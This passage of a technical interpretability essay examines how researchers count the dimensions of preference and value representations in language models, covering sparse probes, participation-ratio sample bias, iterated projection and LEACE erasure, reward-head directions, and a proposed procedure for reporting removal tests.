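| Separate scalar probes for m contexts | m |
| PCA on n activations with d coordinates | as many as the researcher keeps, up to the smaller of d and n − 1 |

The classifier can use at most K − 1 directions because its predictions depend only on the gaps between the K class scores. With two classes, "preferred" and "rejected", it can use only one. Hewitt and Liang's 45-tag probes could have used 44 directions, so the finding that 10 were nearly enough was informative.

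PCA does not determine how many dimensions to keep, so the number depends on the researcher's stopping rule. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), for example, counts the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. Suppose one component explains half the variance and a hundred others explain 0.5% each. A researcher would report one dimension with a 50% threshold and 91 with a 95% threshold.

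A method that returns one direction per fit may return a different one when the contrast changes. *The Value Axis* (2026) compares two directions that could each be taken for a model's sense of value. The "boundary axis" seems to track how good something is in general, while the "value axis" seems to track how confident the assistant is in its own course of action. Steering along the boundary axis raised the rate at which models picked a word they had been trained to prefer from 37.7% to 44.1%. Along the value axis, both positive and negative steering lowered that rate. If the researchers had extracted only one of these axes, they would have had a single value direction to report.

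### A scalar probe averages over contexts

Suppose a preference depends on accuracy and brevity, with weights of 3 and 1 when the prompt asks for a contract, and 1 and 3 when it asks for a text message. Half the prompts are of each kind, and the two attributes vary independently and equally. If a researcher fits one scalar probe to all the utilities by least squares, the best weight vector is the average, (2, 2), which is wrong for both kinds of prompt.

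The fit looks good anyway. For a contract, the probe's error is

$$(3a + b) - (2a + 2b) = a - b$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $b$ is brevity. The error has a variance of 2 and the utility has a variance of 10, so the probe explains 80% of the variance and correlates at 0.89 with the utilities. The true weight vectors are 53 degrees apart.

The problem becomes harder to see when one context is rare. If 80% of the prompts ask for contracts, the probe's weights become (2.6, 1.4) and the overall correlation rises to 0.93, but the correlation for text messages is only 0.73.

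Features that already account for the context would avoid this, but they can't help when annotators disagree, because the text doesn't show who will judge it. For that case, Dong and colleagues split the avoidable loss of a single pooled score into two parts, one from preferences that the features fail to distinguish and one from conflicts that no single score can represent. As the features become more detailed, the lower bound on the first part falls and the lower bound on the second rises.

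### Sparsity penalties and correlated coordinates

Some studies count coordinates instead of directions. They usually fit the probe with an L1 penalty, also called the lasso, which minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i - b)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

The penalty on a weight is proportional to the weight's absolute value, so a coordinate that adds too little accuracy gets a weight of exactly zero. Ridge regression penalizes the square of each weight, which is almost zero for small weights, so it leaves nearly every weight nonzero.

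When several coordinates carry the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. Suppose two standardized coordinates correlate with utility at 0.60 and 0.59, and with each other at 0.99. At almost any penalty strength, the lasso gives the second coordinate a weight of zero, although it predicts utility nearly as well as the first. Ridge regression with a moderate penalty would give them weights of about 0.33 and 0.24. So a short list of nonzero weights shows that a few coordinates are enough to predict utility, but other coordinates may carry the same information.

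### Word order: 12 coordinates out of 2,560

*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* reported about 12 nonzero weights. The researchers took 75 pairs of concepts, such as "men and women", in eight languages, for a total of 600 phrases. For each phrase, they counted how often each order appeared in web text and computed $p$, the share of the more common order. Their probe predicted $|p - 0.5|$, so it measures how strong the preference is, not which order is more common.

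The researchers trained the probe on activations from Qwen3-4B and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, keeping all eight versions of each concept in the same fold. With a weak penalty, the rank correlation between predicted and actual strength peaked at 0.576, at layer 14. A stronger penalty lowered it to 0.522 at the same layer and left an average of 12.2 nonzero weights per fold. They conclude that the model does not spread preference strength across the whole activation.

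The other 2,548 coordinates may well carry the same information. We could test this by checking whether the five folds selected the same coordinates and how well a probe does without them, but the study reports neither result.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.522 correlation reflects word order. Chinese and Japanese phrases often have nearly fixed orders, so their preferences are stronger on average, and a probe can gain accuracy just by recognizing the language. The researchers held out concepts but not languages. If every Chinese and Japanese phrase had a stronger preference than every phrase in the other six languages, a probe that only recognized those two languages would reach a rank correlation of 0.75. The real separation is less clean, so language might account for some or most of the result. The correlation was already 0.367 at the first layer listed, which also suggests that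 fairly superficial information accounts for much of it.

The causal test is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers averaged the weight vectors from the five folds, giving a vector with up to 61 nonzero coordinates, and added multiples of it to the activations at layer 14. If the model used this direction to represent strength, positive pushes should sharpen preferences and negative ones weaken them. Large positive pushes instead flattened preferences, most clearly in Indonesian and Russian. Negative pushes also weakened the model's preferred order for "men and women", except in Chinese and Japanese, where the model was almost certain to begin with. General damage to the activations could cause both effects. A push of the same size in a random direction would test this, but the researchers report no such control.

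### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) make a similar claim about coordinates they call value neurons. "Value" here means expected reward, which in most of their experiments is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. Expected reward is related to preference but isn't a choice between options.

They trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict this reward from an activation. They then ranked the coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on each, and cut the lowest-ranked ones without retraining the probe. Cutting 99% of the coordinates left the AUC about the same at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

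The AUC averaged only 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, even with the pruning level chosen to give the best result. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it gave a higher AUC than the value neurons on both benchmarks. If much of the signal is as simple as question length, it is not surprising that a few coordinates can carry it.

Xu and colleagues' intervention had a larger effect. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they zeroed the top 1% of value neurons (about 36 of 3,584 coordinates) in one layer. Accuracy on a set of competition math problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing a random 1% changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

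Random coordinates are a weak control, because a few coordinates in language models have far larger values than the rest, and removing those could disrupt almost anything. Xu and colleagues therefore tested removing several known kinds of outlier in layer 2. Removing "rogue dimensions" caused the largest drop among these, 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for removing the value neurons. These outliers evidently don't explain the whole effect, but the researchers call their intervention results preliminary and still list large activations as a possible confound.

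The intervention shows that the selected coordinates matter for solving problems, but not that they matter because they encode expected success. Losing almost any ability could have reduced the model's accuracy to 1.2%. The intervention also doesn't show that the other 99% of coordinates lack information about expected success. Testing that would require training a new probe on them.

The lists also change between related models. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, and found an intersection over union of 0.283 between the two top-1% sets, which means they share about 44% of their members. This overlap is far above chance, so the selection is not arbitrary. The differences may reflect real changes during training, or the probe may have selected different members of a correlated group.

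### Counts that come out too high

Some counting rules err in the other direction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) asks how many components of a transformer decide the next token, counting each feed-forward unit or attention channel as one component. Some components raise the chosen token's score and others lower it. In Oskin's main model, the reductions add up to about 20 times the net effect.

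Suppose the supporting pushes add up to 21 and the opposing ones to 20, for a net score of 1. We need to count nearly every component that matters at all to cover 90% of the total push of 41, but only the few strongest supporters to reach 90% of the net score. Across 18 models, the first rule gives between 3,000 and 200,000 components per prediction, while the second gives dozens.

Counting supporting components until they reach the net score would be hard to justify on its own, because it ignores the components that push against the prediction. But Oskin also kept only eight components at the position of the prediction, set all the others there to zero, and found that the main model still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components never did this in 115 predictions. This supports the smaller counts, although the computation at earlier positions was left intact.

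### The participation ratio and its sample-size bias

The participation ratio counts dimensions without a threshold. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, then

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

When $k$ components have equal variance and the rest have none, this measure equals $k$. In the earlier example, with one component at 50% of the variance and a hundred at 0.5% each, it is about 4, compared with 1 and 91 from the two thresholds.

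With few samples, the standard estimate is much too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, explain why. For activations $x$ and $x'$ from two different texts, with the mean subtracted, the same quantity is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,|x|^2\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(x\cdot x')^2}$$

The usual calculation averages the denominator over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. Suppose the data are isotropic, with a variance of 1 in each of $d$ dimensions. Two different samples have an average squared dot product of $d$, but a sample paired with itself gives about $d^2$. One pair in $n$ is of this kind, so the average is about $d + d^2/n$, and the estimate becomes

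$$PR \approx \frac{d^2}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{nd}{n+d}$$

With 4,096 true dimensions and 175 samples, this is about 168. The self-pairs make up less than 1% of all pairs but 96% of the denominator.

When the data are not isotropic, Chun and colleagues give an approximate rule that also covers experiments that record only some of the neurons. Every coordinate of a language model is available, so for such a model the rule reduces to

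$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{D}$$

where $D$ is the value with unlimited texts. It assumes that the activations have similar lengths.

| True value D | 175 samples | 483 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 50 | 39 | 45 | 50 |
| 500 | 130 | 246 | 476 |
| 4,096 | 168 | 432 | 2,906 |

A small sample lowers the participation ratio only slightly when its true value is small. The Valence-Assent Axis came from a set of just 175 value statements from Lu and colleagues, but its leading component has 26.3% of the variance, which limits the ratio to about 14. The bias is negligible in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which applies the measure to 12,442 people's answers to 15 survey questions. Even a true value of 15, the maximum for 15 questions, would be estimated as 14.98.

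Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by averaging only over distinct samples, and also over distinct coordinates if the experiment recorded only some of them. They tested this on synthetic data with 50 true dimensions. With 200 samples and 100 recorded coordinates, the usual estimate would be about 29 according to their rule, while the corrected estimate stayed close to 50.

They then applied it to a Llama 3 model with 4,096-dimensional activations, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of these activations, so they could only test whether the estimate held steady as they used fewer sentences. The corrected estimate held steady, while the usual one fell. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as the corrected one did. Comparing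 layers at the same sample size therefore seems safer than relying on any single estimate.

### Outliers and noise

A single extreme coordinate can also lower the participation ratio, as *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) points out. If one of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1, the ratio is about 2, compared with 4,095 without that coordinate. Standardizing the coordinates first avoids this.

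A low participation ratio can even be a sign of failed training. Oskin trained eight copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. The five that trained properly had ratios of 98 to 107 in their early layers, and the three that failed had ratios of 30 to 46.

Noise has the opposite effect because it adds a little variance in every direction. Suppose a signal has a variance of 100 along each of two directions, and noise adds 0.1 along each of the 4,096 directions in the space. The participation ratio rises from 2 to 18.5.

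Chun and colleagues correct for noise by measuring every sample twice. When they multiply two activations, they take one from each measurement, so that independent errors average out. A language model gives practically the same activations each time it reads the same text, so a researcher would need two wordings of each item. Any change in activations between the wordings would then count as noise, which is reasonable for a preference that should not depend on wording.

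Even with both corrections, the participation ratio counts all the variation in the activations, not just the part related to preference.

### Letting the data choose the number

To test for a second preference direction, a researcher needs a readout that can use more than one direction. The researcher can give all contexts the same $r$ directions, let each context weight them differently, and raise $r$ until accuracy on held-out pairs stops improving. In the example with contracts and text messages, one direction leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and adding a second explains the rest.

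*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models of simple reinforcement-learning agents' preferences between goals, using 1 to 32 latent dimensions. The error fell steadily up to 8 dimensions and then levelled off, close to the 10 features of the objects in the task.

Another option is to fit a separate probe in each context and compare the weight vectors. This can overstate the number of dimensions, because estimation error alone makes the vectors differ. Gilg and colleagues' seven persona probes have an average cosine of 0.09, which allows a participation ratio of up to 6.7. That is probably too high, since the probes partly transfer between personas. However, Gilg and colleagues found no sign of the preference common to all personas that we would expect on some accounts of a single agent behind them.

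The cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of the same persona's tasks is a good reference point for the cosine between personas. If the same-persona cosine were only 0.3, a cosine of 0.09 between personas would be about 0.3 without estimation error, because independent errors shrink both cosines by the same factor.

Whichever method a study uses to count dimensions, it should repeat the count on smaller samples to check whether the estimate still depends on sample size. If the true participation ratio is 20, doubling the sample from 175 to 350 raises the estimate only from 18 to 19. If the true ratio is 500, the same doubling raises it from 130 to 206.

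The sample size should be the number of independent items. The 600 phrases in the word-order study come from 75 concepts. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) uses 450 texts, made by paraphrasing one short story for each of nine emotions 50 times. Averaging the texts for each emotion gives nine averages, which can differ along at most eight directions, however many paraphrases go into each.

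## Removing a direction and testing what remains

A researcher who suspects a second preference direction can look for it by deleting the first and training a new probe on what remains. If the new probe can still predict choices, the deleted direction did not hold all the information about them. In an ablation, the researcher deletes the direction while the model runs and checks whether its choices change.

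The results depend heavily on which direction the researcher deletes. Deleting a trained probe's direction often leaves most of the information in place, while deleting a different direction computed from the same data can erase it in one step.

### Deleting a direction once and repeatedly

Deleting a unit direction $w$ from an activation $h$ uses the same formula as the length correction for reward models:

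$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$$

Iterated projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats this step:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Some researchers then treat the number of deletions as the number of directions that hold the concept.

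The earlier example of a utility with a noisy copy showed why a single deletion can fail. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simpler version where an activation stores a binary label twice, $h = (y, y)$. Let $y$ be +1 for preferred options and −1 for rejected ones. Deleting the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, so the label can still be read from the second.

The average activations of the two groups are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the mean-difference direction is (1, 1), or about (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. The activation $(y, y)$ has a component of $1.41y$ along this direction. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 0), so removing one direction erases both copies of $y$.

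Trained probes usually point in a different direction from the mean difference because they correct for noise. Let $c$ be the vector of covariances between each activation coordinate and the label, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations. For a binary label, $c$ points along the mean difference. A least-squares probe has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}c$, which makes it accurate, but the direction to delete is $c$.

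In an earlier example, one coordinate contained the utility plus a disturbance and the other contained the disturbance alone. The probe's direction was (1, −1) and $c$ was (1, 0). If the utility and the disturbance have equal variance, deleting the probe's direction leaves a mixture of one part utility and two parts disturbance, which still correlates with the utility at 0.45. A second round deletes this mixture, so iterated projection counts two directions even though deleting (1, 0) would have been enough. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove that the count in this setup is two whenever the first coordinate contains any of the disturbance, and one when it contains none.

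### One direction can always erase a binary label

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every labelled group has the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so if those activations are equal, the probe can't score one group higher on average. Under the usual convex training losses, varying the scores around a shared average never lowers the loss.

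The averages of two groups differ along a single line, so deleting that line is enough to stop a linear probe from telling the groups apart. The same holds for a utility if the probe minimizes squared error, because $c$ is then still a single vector. A new linear probe is therefore mathematically guaranteed to fail after $c$ is deleted, and its failure doesn't show how many concepts the preference involves.

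In the earlier preference data, preferred responses were both better and longer, and the mean difference was $0.5u + 1.2v$, with $u$ for quality and $v$ for length. Deleting that single direction removes all linear information about which response people preferred, even though the preference involved two concepts. Both concepts are still partly readable from what remains, which correlates with quality at 0.51 and with length at −0.86.

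Belrose and colleagues also derive the edit that changes the activations least. For a single label, their formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot c}\,c, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}c$$

where μ is the average activation. The probe's weights $w$ measure how much to remove, and $c$ is the direction along which to remove it. In the example with the disturbance, this edit subtracts exactly the utility from the first coordinate and keeps the disturbance in both. Simply deleting (1, 0) would also erase the utility, but it would remove the first coordinate's disturbance too.

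The guarantee has two limits. The first is that it doesn't cover every measure of success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the groups better than chance when their averages are equal. Suppose members of one group score +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, while everyone in the other group scores 0. Both averages are 0, but a member of the first group outranks a member of the second 90% of the time.

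The other limit, which matters more for preferences, is that the guarantee covers only the pooled data. In the earlier case, the weights on accuracy and brevity are 3 and 1 for contracts, and 1 and 3 for text messages. Pooling equal numbers of both gives a $c$ of (2, 2). Deleting $c$ leaves accuracy minus brevity, which has no correlation with utility overall, but a correlation of +0.45 among contracts and −0.45 among text messages. Separate probes for each context therefore find a second preference direction that a new probe trained on all the data misses.

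### "Refit the Probe"

Jiang tested how much information survives when researchers delete a probe's own direction, and how much a model depends on it. The experiments used small models on formal tasks, not preferences:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even.
- Permutations: the combined effect of a series of reorderings of three objects.
- Bracket depth: how many brackets are open at each point.

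Most of the models had four layers and 128 numbers per activation. The models included a transformer and four designs that carry a running state through the text, such as Mamba. Jiang trained four copies of each for every task, for a total of 60 models.

Jiang deleted the probe's direction and then trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. For a Mamba model on parity, for example, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Accuracy also recovered on tasks with more than two labels when Jiang deleted all the directions the probe used.

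Deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy on bracket depth by close to a third, but deletions on parity and permutations reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. These results don't show that the transformer needs its record of bracket depth or that the other models don't need theirs, because the information was still there in both cases.

Jiang then used iterated projection to delete a whole subspace. On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations of task and model design now lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced that accuracy by at most 4%.

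The results below come from two pretrained models, with 130 and 160 million parameters, that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. The losses are shares of above-chance accuracy. Chance is 50% for parity and about 9% for bracket depth.

| Task and model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Loss from found subspace | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 98.1% | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.024 |
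| Parity, Mamba-130M | 98.0% | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Bracket depth, Pythia-160M | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba-130M | 98.7% | 49.2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The parity results clearly show that a model can seem not to use a representation when the researcher deletes only one direction of it. But these results vary a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The bracket results are weaker evidence because Jiang deleted 256 of the 768 directions, and deleting that many random directions already harms the model.

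It is less clear how much of the loss came from removing the label itself. Parity is a binary label, so by the theorem, removing one well-estimated direction would have erased all linear information about it. Iterated projection removed many more directions, some of which may have carried other information the models needed. Jiang matched the random subspaces for size but reports variance-matched controls only for single directions.

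Belrose and colleagues had seen this kind of side effect in BERT, a 2018 language model, when they compared two ways of removing information about parts of speech. After twenty rounds of iterated projection had deleted 360 dimensions, a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than chance. Their method needed to delete only 17 dimensions to prevent this. Iterated projection damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while their method damaged them most at layer 11. The choice of method could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about where the model uses parts of speech.

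In one of Jiang's models, a small Mamba model, deleting 23 directions reduced the parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the model still solved the task just as well. It evidently did not need linear information about parity at that layer.

Deleting a probe's direction sometimes works. In Fein and colleagues' study of reward-model biases, most second classifiers performed close to chance after one deletion. A strong penalty on large weights could produce this result, because increasing the penalty brings the probe's direction closer to $c$.

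### The variance check

A deletion can also have little effect because the activations barely vary along the chosen direction. Researchers often standardize each coordinate before they train a probe, then convert the weights back by dividing each by its coordinate's standard deviation. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 and receive equal weights. After conversion, the second weight is 100 times the first, so the direction lies almost entirely along the second coordinate. Because that coordinate hardly varies, deleting the direction barely changes the activations.

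Jiang therefore compared the variance along each probe's direction with the variance along random directions. Most probe directions had tens of times as much variance as random ones, but for the pretrained Mamba model on parity, the ratio averaged 1.0. Deleting that direction had reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.02%, even though deleting the subspace removed most of it. Jiang treats any single-direction result as uninterpretable when the ratio is below three.

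### Deleting the preference vector repeatedly

Gilg and colleagues ran iterated projection on Gemma-3-27B, removing the preference vector first. After each removal, they measured how well a new probe predicted utilities on familiar topics and on an unseen one.

As Gilg and colleagues deleted one direction after another, the correlation barely fell on familiar topics but collapsed after the first deletion on unseen topics. They conclude that only the preference vector generalizes across topics, and that the later directions encode topic-specific confounds.

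This explanation is plausible because topic alone can predict a good part of a task's utility, and information about topic can remain after many directions are removed. The test used 13 topics, whose average activations can differ along as many as 12 directions. If a researcher counted every direction that predicts utilities on familiar topics, the count would include many that reflect topic rather than preference.

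However, the collapse on unseen topics could occur even if there is more than one general preference direction. A single probe trained on pooled data could not use a direction whose effect reverses between contexts, like the one left over in the example with contracts and text messages. Changing the context is a better way to look for such a direction.

Gilg and colleagues applied their first three directions to activations recorded under 20 other persona prompts. The first direction had a median correlation of 0.58 with each persona's own utilities, and the second had 0.55. The third averaged about 0.50 for personas with positive or intrinsic values, but only about 0.16 for prompts that explicitly reversed the model's usual preferences. They conclude that the shifts between personas occupy at least two dimensions, with a third component that is sensitive to reversals.

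The similar scores of the first two directions are not strong evidence for two dimensions. The second could carry a noisy copy of the same information, as in the $(y, y)$ example. It could also score well without tracking any shift in tastes if the personas' tastes resemble the default ones. The third direction is more informative, because it fails on a particular kind of persona and so can't simply be a copy of the first. To settle the question, we would need to know whether two directions together predict a persona's utilities better than either does alone.

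### Why the deletion changed so few choices

In a separate test, Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from the activations at every token while Gemma chose between tasks. They ran each choice three times and compared the most common answer with the unmodified model's. The answers agreed on 98–99% of pairs at every layer tested, including the layer where steering with the vector works best. When they removed random directions instead, agreement was between 75% and 97%.

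Oddly, deleting a random direction had a larger effect than deleting the preference vector. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many other directions, so the model can still choose without this one, while deleting a random direction may disrupt some of the directions it does use.

The first half of this explanation fits their other results. New probes could still predict utilities on familiar topics after the deletion, so the model still had much of the information. By Jiang's argument, the 98–99% agreement then shows only that the model doesn't need this particular direction, and leaves open whether its choices depend on its evaluation of the tasks.

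The second half is less convincing. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with any given direction, so deleting it removes almost nothing from each direction the model uses.

Some deletions of a single random direction changed up to a quarter of the choices. This is evidence against a weaker reading that the paper also mentions, that deleting any one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter.

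A third possibility is that the random deletions removed more of each activation. The formula subtracts the whole projection, including any part that is the same for every input. Suppose one coordinate always has a value near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A random direction typically has a weight of about 0.014 on the large coordinate, so deleting it moves every activation by around 14 units. A coordinate that never changes doesn't help a probe make predictions, so the probe may put almost no weight on it, and deleting the probe's direction might move activations by only about one unit. Language models have a few coordinates with very large values, so this could explain why deleting random directions did more damage.

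The activations may also vary unusually little along the preference vector. Gilg's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, standardized the activations before training, which can tilt a direction towards coordinates that barely vary. If the later study did the same, the variance check would be especially useful. It would also be easy to compare how much each deletion changes the activations, which would show whether the random directions were a fair control.

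### Counts that depend on the coordinates

Even without topic confounds, the number of directions deleted depends on the coordinates as well as the concept. Jin and colleagues show this by changing the coordinates in ways that preserve all the information. In one test, they built a target that needed exactly two directions in an eight-dimensional space. Iterated projection found two directions when they only rotated the axes, but it found all eight in every trial when they stretched the space along different directions.

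Jin and colleagues saw a milder effect in a real video model, whose activations they used to detect whether a hand was touching an object. Before deletion, probes had an AUC of 0.822 in both the original and the stretched coordinates. After ten deletions, the AUC was 0.665 in the original coordinates but averaged 0.776 in the stretched ones. The label looked more widely distributed in the stretched version, even though both contained the same information.

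Stretching changes the count because deletion depends on which directions are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues prove that the sequence of deletions stays the same if the researcher transforms the measure of angles along with the coordinates. One way is to rescale the activations so that every direction has equal variance. The probe's direction and $c$ then coincide, and one deletion erases a single label. But they caution that this scale is no more "correct" than others.

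Estimation error can also inflate the number of directions found. In another test, Jin and colleagues generated data with 1,024 coordinates, only one of which determined the label. They estimated the mean difference from a sample, removed that direction, and trained a new probe on fresh data. With 100 samples, the new probe still had an AUC of 0.881. With 8,000, the AUC fell to 0.572. Someone who had used the smaller sample might have reported a second direction because the first was estimated inaccurately.

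### How to run and report a removal test

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Divide the items into three groups that share no tasks or templates. Use one to estimate the direction, another to train the new probe, and the last to test it. Repeat with smaller samples to see how much of the leftover accuracy comes from estimation error.
2. Delete the probe's direction and, in a separate run, delete $c$. If a new probe recovers after the first deletion but not after the second, the recovery is no evidence of a second concept.
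3. Test the new probes on unseen topics, and train separate ones for each persona or kind of prompt. This helps to separate topic confounds from preferences that change with the context.
4. For an ablation, use random directions that have similar variance and change the activations by a similar amount. Train a new probe on the ablated activations before interpreting any change in the model's choices.
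5. Report changes in choice separately for close and lopsided pairs, since even a harmful deletion may leave the easy choices intact.

A count from iterated projection also needs a description of how the researcher obtained it. Jin and colleagues ask for the measure of angles, the type of probe, its penalty, the sample and the stopping rule, among other details. For preferences, it makes sense to give separate counts for familiar and unseen topics. In Gilg and colleagues' data, the count would be large for familiar topics and one for unseen topics.

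Researchers should also state in their conclusions what the deletion removed. If choices stay the same after they delete a probe's direction, the model can choose without that direction. A much stronger conclusion, that the model can choose without linear information about utility at that layer, requires choices to stay the same after a deletion that makes new probes fail in every context. Even then, the model may hold the information in a nonlinear form or recover it from another layer.

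## Why a reward model always has a reward direction

Most reward models end with a single weight vector, so their last activation contains a direction that predicts the score perfectly, whatever they have learned to reward. Deleting that direction is therefore a weaker test than deleting one where the model could have stored its preference in many other places.

### The score is a projection

A standard reward model reads a prompt and a response, takes the final activation $h$ at the last token, and computes

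$$r = w\cdot h + b$$

where $w$ is the weight vector of the reward head and $b$ is a constant. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a direction, and projecting $h$ onto that direction gives $(r-b)/|w|$. The projection therefore ranks any set of responses exactly as the score does. This would hold even if $w$ were random and the model had never seen a preference pair, and it holds whether the score reflects one attribute or a thousand.

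Steering is just as predictable, because adding $\alpha$ units of the direction to $h$ raises every response's score by $\alpha|w|$. Deleting the direction gives every response the score $b$, although a new probe might still predict the old scores from other, correlated coordinates. So of the four claims that "low-dimensional" can stand for, prediction and steering hold automatically for the score at this point in the network, but removal and low variance do not.

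The match with people's choices isn't automatic either. If a reward model agrees with people on 70% of pairs, its reward direction does too.

A least-squares probe trained on the model's own scores will recover $w$, given enough data. With 4,096 coordinates, there are 4,097 unknowns (the weights and the constant). Each activation gives one exact equation, so 4,097 activations in general position are enough. If the activations never vary along some direction, the data cannot determine the component of $w$ in that direction, but that component doesn't affect how the scores compare.

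When some directions have very little variance, a probe can also predict the score well while pointing far away from $w$. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and $w$ is (0.1, 1). The first coordinate then contributes ten times as much to the spread of scores as the second, so a probe with a penalty on large weights may use only the first. Its predictions correlate with the score at 0.995, but it points 84 degrees away from $w$. A low cosine between a probe and the reward head is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things.

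The reward direction depends on the training data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how scores change when only the head is trained and the activations stay fixed. Each training pair adds a multiple of its chosen-minus-rejected difference to $w$, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. If $w$ starts at zero, the first step over the whole dataset makes it proportional to the mean difference. In the earlier example, length made up 85% of that difference, so after this step the head would mostly detect length. This can change, because later steps reweight the pairs and developers usually train the layers below the head too.

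### The final normalization

In most current models, $h$ is a normalized version of the residual stream $s$. Llama models, for example, divide the stream by its root-mean-square size and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain $g$. The score is then

$$r = \frac{(g\odot w)\cdot s}{\mathrm{rms}(s)} + b$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. We can fold the gains into the weight vector, but not the division, because the size of the stream differs between inputs. Suppose response A has a projection of 4 and a size of 2, while response B has a projection of 3 and a size of 1. With $b = 0$, A scores 2 and B scores 3, even though A has the larger projection.

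The exact reward direction exists only after the normalization. Before it, the score depends on the angle between the residual stream and $g\odot w$. If the responses' activations have similar sizes, which is easy to check, a fixed direction in the stream will rank the responses almost as the model does.

### Choosing between "A" and "B"

An ordinary language model has no reward head, but its choice between two answer tokens has the same form. The model stores an output vector $u$ for every token and multiplies it by the final activation to get that token's score. When we compare two tokens, the rest of the vocabulary cancels out:

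$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = (u_A - u_B)\cdot h$$

This is a reward head with $w = u_A - u_B$ and no constant term, so every model has a direction in its final activation that perfectly predicts which of the two answers it favors, on every topic.

The reward direction may not encode any evaluation of the options. If a researcher shows two tasks in random order, "A" is the more attractive task half the time, so the direction encodes which label the model is about to write. Gilg and colleagues avoided this by recording activations while the model read one task at a time.

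Lu and colleagues read their Valence-Assent Axis just before the model gave an A/B answer. At the last layer, some direction would inevitably predict the verdict. But they used layer 28, well before the end of the network, where the formula doesn't guarantee such a direction. It also doesn't guarantee that the same axis would shift judgments in other tasks, as theirs did. The formula guarantees less for their 0–9 ratings, because ten output vectors can differ along as many as nine directions.

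### When some prompts call for short answers

A reward model can have a single reward direction at its output even if its preference reverses from one prompt to the next. Suppose an early layer stores two numbers. The first, $t$, is +1 if the prompt calls for a long answer and −1 if it calls for a short one. The second, $\ell$, is +1 if the response is long and −1 if it is short. The reward is +1 when the two numbers match and −1 when they don't.

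| Prompt calls for | Response | $t$ | $\ell$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Short | Short | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Long | Short | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Short | Long | −1 | +1 | −1 |

As in the earlier example of warmth and precision, no fixed direction on the two inputs gives this reward. A linear readout has the form $at + c\ell + b$, so its values always add up to $2b$ over the two matching cases and also over the two mismatched cases. But the rewards add up to 2 over the matching cases and −2 over the mismatched ones.

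A later layer can solve this by computing

$$m = |t + \ell| - 1$$

which is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Two units are enough for the absolute value, one active when the sum is positive and the other when it is negative. The layer writes $m$ to a third coordinate, and a head with weights (0, 0, 1) reads off the reward.

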